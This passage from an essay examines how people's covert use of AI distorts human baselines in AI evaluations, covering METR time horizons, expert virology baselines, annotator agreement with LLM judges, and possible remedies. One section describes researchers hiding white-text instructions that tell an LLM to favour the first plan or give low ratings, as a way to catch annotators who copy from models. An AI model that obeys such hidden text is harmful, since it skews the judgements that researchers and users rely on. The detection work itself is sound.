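
Other features of the test probably lowered the experts' scores. Liu and colleagues note that an expert would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool instead of writing a script, and that some submissions contained coding errors. They also suspect that early feedback would have improved the experts' later work. A low human score therefore doesn't prove that the experts worked at their best, even if none of them cheated.

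Virology baselines have a further problem, because experts are allowed to look things up. In the expert baselines from Zhang et al., participants had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues. This is sensible, since virologists don't work from memory. But an expert who searches the web can come across an AI summary without looking for one, and a chatbot is the quickest way to research an unfamiliar question in 15 minutes.

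The study had expert baselines for four benchmarks, and novices with LLMs beat the experts on three of them. Covert AI use by the experts would have made those wins look smaller than they were. It might also help explain why the novices did not beat the experts on the fourth.

### Time

METR measures what an AI agent can do by its 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human expert time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. If baseliners (the people who supply the human times) secretly use AI, METR will underestimate both the task lengths and the agent's time horizon.

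Take a task that needs 60 minutes without AI and 30 minutes with it. If 30% of baseliners use AI, the ordinary average is

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51 minutes

METR uses the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the times. If a task takes 60 minutes without AI and 30 minutes with it, and 30% of people use AI, the geometric mean is 60^0.7 × 30^0.3, or about 49 minutes. In general, if AI makes people s times as fast and a share c of them use it, the recorded time is the true time divided by s^c.

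An error of this size in every task shortens the horizon by the same proportion. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, models an agent's chance of success on a task as

σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ, converts any number into a probability. The chance of success depends only on the ratio of h to t, so if every recorded t is 19% too short, the best-fitting h is also 19% too short, and a true horizon of two hours is estimated as about 97 minutes.

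The trend in time horizons is less sensitive to this error than their level. A uniform error shortens every model's horizon by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the estimated doubling time. In the example, it delays the date at which models appear to reach a given horizon by 0.3 doublings, or less than two months if horizons double every six months. But baseliners have more reason to cheat on an eight-hour task than on a ten-minute one. If only the long tasks are contaminated, the newest models' horizons are underestimated the most, and progress looks slower than it is.

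METR counts only successful attempts, which can make contamination worse. Suppose 30% of attempts involve AI, and 90% of those succeed, compared with 50% of the rest. AI users then account for 44% of the successes, and the recorded time falls to about 44 minutes.

A single baseliner who uses AI can also distort a task's recorded time. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR's current suite has 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. The recorded time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three baseliners take 60 minutes and a fourth takes 30 with AI, the recorded time is about 50 minutes. If the fourth has an AI agent do nearly everything and finishes in six minutes, the recorded time drops to about 34 minutes. The ordinary average would be 46.5 minutes, but the geometric mean gives more weight to very short times. Errors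 in single tasks partly average out across the suite, but they matter to anyone who quotes the length of a particular task.

### METR's rules for its baseliners

Most of the human times in the original study came from HCAST, a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hired professionals from those fields and recorded their screens and audio for manual review. It told them not to use ChatGPT, the coding assistant Copilot or any other AI tool, but it allowed web searches and said that Google did not count as an AI tool, so a baseliner who read an AI summary above the search results arguably did not break the rules.

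METR paid bonuses for completing a task and for finishing it faster than other baseliners, which also rewarded undetected AI use.

Some baseliners used forbidden AI tools. The study kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460, after removing failures, attempts at tasks outside the study, and attempts with problems such as "using disallowed AI tools". It doesn't report how many attempts were removed for AI use. If 5% of the kept attempts involved undetected AI use that halved their completion times, the task lengths would be only about 3% too short.

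Other errors are probably much larger. METR (2026) estimates that different conventions for human times could change the horizon by a factor of more than 1.25, while even the 30% contamination in the example changes it by a factor of only 1.23. On several issues from one of METR's own code repositories, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Familiarity with the project made far more difference than a chatbot was likely to make in early 2025.

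Unfamiliarity with the code makes tasks look longer than they would be for an insider, but leaving out failed attempts makes them look shorter, as does covert AI use.

The study also used six tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, for which METR openly allowed AI tools. Each task is assigned a length of eight hours, regardless of how fast people work. To succeed, a model must reach the average human score after about eight hours. The study warns that AI may have raised those scores, which would make the models seem less capable.

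Covert use would be a bigger problem in a baseline collected today. If AI makes a baseliner ten times as fast, 30% contamination halves the recorded time. Baselines also have to cover longer tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the current suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models can do almost all of it, and calls for much longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Tasks longer than that take a person several days, so baseliners will have time to consult a chatbot in the evenings.

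### Baselines built on the fastest people

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) takes its human solving times from a website where people compete to solve mathematical programming problems. It uses the five fastest times for each of 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026. According to the paper, some of these solvers may have used AI, especially on the later problems.

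A human baseline taken from the five fastest solvers is very sensitive to contamination. If 500 people attempt a problem and 2% of them use AI, there are ten AI users. If AI makes them much faster than everyone else, the five fastest solvers will all be AI users, and the baseline will include no unaided work even though 98% of the solvers were honest. The median time of all solvers would hardly change.

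A baseline that uses the best score, like the one in *TasteVal*, has the same weakness. The median is the safest choice when researchers suspect that a few participants cheated, but it measures typical performance. Researchers who want to know whether a model surpasses the best people should instead verify each top performance, for example by reviewing a full screen recording.

### Agreement

Many researchers now have an LLM grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. To show that the LLM's grades can be trusted, they compare them with human grades. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviews studies from 2023 to 2025 on language models that generate longer texts, and finds a rapid shift towards using human judgements to validate LLM graders. If the human annotators copied their judgements from an LLM, the comparison is partly between one model and another.

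Suppose annotators choose between two answers, and each annotator agrees with the model 70% of the time when working alone. If they copy 30% of their verdicts from the model, agreement rises to

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 100% = 79%

Researchers often combine several annotators' verdicts by majority vote, which magnifies the error. With three annotators whose disagreements with the model are independent, the majority agrees with the model 78% of the time if nobody copies and 89% if each annotator copies 30% of their verdicts from the model.

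Agreement between any two annotators also rises, from 58% to 67%, because copied verdicts match one another. Researchers usually treat high agreement as a sign of careful work, so cheating makes the data look better on their standard quality check. Some of the problem remains even when the annotators use a different model from the judge, since models often give the same verdict.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with the rest. The paper warns that a model can pass if the annotators are weak and often disagree. A model can also pass if annotators copy from it, because their labels will match the model's more closely than those of a colleague who worked unaided. Readers can spot weak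 annotators from their low agreement with one another, but copying raises agreement, so this check won't reveal it.

By contrast, a finding that people and models disagree is hard to attribute to copying. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) asked 321 people on Prolific to rate how distressed the writers of Reddit posts seemed. The posts came from six communities, such as veterans and mothers, and the researchers tested models against labels from members of each community. Where members saw little or no distress, freely downloadable models matched them only 31–44% of the time and mostly rated the distress too high. Raters from outside the communities erred about equally in both directions, so there is no sign that they copied from such models. If some members did copy, the real disagreement between members and models would be even larger.

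### The annotator caught in a pilot

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. A copy of the original model graded the plans during training, and stronger models graded most of the results. The only check that did not depend on an LLM's judgement was a study with 25 machine-learning experts, who compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

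In an initial pilot, the researchers caught one annotator using an LLM. They then added hidden instructions in white text and a warning that they would easily detect LLM use and have to remove the annotations. They also told the company that supplied the annotators to enforce a strict ban on LLM use.

A hidden instruction meant to catch LLM use should mark a copied answer without changing its verdict. One instruction did this by asking for an odd phrase in the written justification. Others told an LLM to prefer the first plan or to give an occasional low rating. These are riskier because they distort any copied verdict that the researchers miss.

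In the main study, the experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons. Their judgements don't look copied from an LLM. The majority verdict of three leading LLMs matched the experts' majority only 69% of the time, a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The LLMs were also much stricter, each agreeing less than half the time when the experts decided that a plan met a requirement. This is weak evidence against copying, since an annotator could have used a different model or a more lenient prompt, but widespread copying would probably have produced closer agreement.

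### What published baselines leave out

In the position paper *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines. They drew on research about measurement and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, carry out and report a baseline, then turned the recommendations into a checklist and applied it to each study. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm claims about differences between people and AI, including claims of "super-human" performance.

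*HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports on 101 benchmarks that test models on images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a numerical score. Only one stated a time limit for participants, and one other stated the screen resolution. The audit recorded participant numbers, recruitment and setting, among other details, but had no field for rules on AI use.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks that model reports on chemical and biological risks give the number of participants in a human baseline, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It also asks for the testing conditions and any important differences between the human test and the AI's. A ban on AI use and how it is enforced belong among the testing conditions.

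Baseline reports should also say when people did the work. Benchmarks stay in use for years, and readers can judge which AI tools were available, and how much they could have helped, if they know whether a human score dates from 2021, 2023 or 2026. If several people attempted each item, publishing every attempt lets readers recalculate the result without the fastest or highest-scoring one.

### Supervision and older data

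Supervised testing is the best remedy for short tasks. Labelling images or answering multiple-choice questions takes an hour or two, and a baseline often needs only a few dozen people. Supervision is much harder to arrange when experts are scarce or tasks are long. The experts in *ABC-Bench* spent 175 hours on its three tasks, and supervising them all in person would have meant bringing them to a test site for up to five hours at a time. Making full screen recordings, reviewing a random sample of them, and holding supervised sessions for the highest scorers would cost less and catch most of the cheating that matters.

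Researchers can also reuse human data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Hardly anyone could have used a chatbot then, although programmers already had early AI autocomplete. The main drawback is benchmark contamination, since old questions have often been public for years and models may have trained on them. Old data may also come from careless crowdworkers, and none exist for new tasks.

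Old data is better used to calibrate new data. Researchers can mix some old questions into a new test and compare scores on those questions with earlier participants' scores. Suppose people averaged 60% on the old questions in 2021, and anyone with a chatbot gets them all right. If a similar group now averages 72%, about 30% of its members may have used AI. This estimate assumes the two groups are equally able, and it will be too high if some people found the old answers online instead. Even so, it can warn researchers of possible AI use without relying on keystrokes or writing style.

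### AI-assisted people as a separate baseline

Researchers can measure AI use instead of treating all of it as cheating. They can recruit one group to work without AI and another to work with it, and report both groups' scores next to the model's own. This shows whether a person adds anything to the model's performance, which an unaided baseline can't show. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices often added nothing.

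Researchers can also use the assisted group to estimate how much covert use could have distorted the unaided group's score. If people average 50% without AI and 80% with it, the unaided group's average rises by about 3 points for every 10% of its members who secretly use AI. People who dislike working without AI can join the assisted group, but researchers who want to compare the two groups should assign participants at random.

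Instructions that allow AI use need to be as precise as instructions that ban it. The human baseline in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) came from 420 people recruited as fact-checkers on Prolific. The instructions allowed them to search for information with AI tools but told them not to rely on AI exclusively. One person could have used AI for a single fact and another for most of an answer, so the average describes neither unaided people nor people making full use of AI. A clearer design would give participants one named model, explain how to use it and record how often they use it.

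An AI-assisted baseline also goes out of date quickly. Scores from people using an early 2025 model are a poor guide to how people would score with a late 2026 model, so the report should name the model and version.

### Does unaided performance still matter?

There is a reasonable case for dropping unaided baselines. An employer deciding whether an AI agent can take over a task will compare it with staff who already use AI, so unaided performance is irrelevant to the decision. Unaided baselines are also becoming less representative, since METR found that many developers won't work without AI, and those who will may not be typical. Measuring ordinary work costs less and may be more useful than testing unusual people under artificial conditions.

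But assisted performance is a poor scale for measuring AI because it changes as AI improves. Suppose a programming task takes eight hours without AI. Once an agent can do it, a programmer may need only 20 minutes to give instructions and check the result. If METR timed people working with that agent, it would record a 20-minute task, and the agent's horizon would be 20 minutes rather than eight hours. Better agents would shorten the recorded times further, so the measured horizon could stay flat or fall while AI improved.

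Some decisions also depend on what people can do without AI. A developer assessing biological risk needs to know what a novice could achieve without its model. Researchers who validate an LLM judge need human verdicts that did not come from an LLM, because otherwise they can't detect errors that models share. A hospital planning for a system failure needs to know how its doctors would cope.

Researchers can often replace the unaided baseline with an assisted one for purchasing decisions. They still need people who work without AI to measure AI progress, check LLM judges and assess dangerous capabilities. They will have to compromise on very long tasks. METR already relies on experts' estimates for some tasks that lack reliable human completion times. A baseliner's chatbot use can't contaminate these estimates, but they may be badly wrong.
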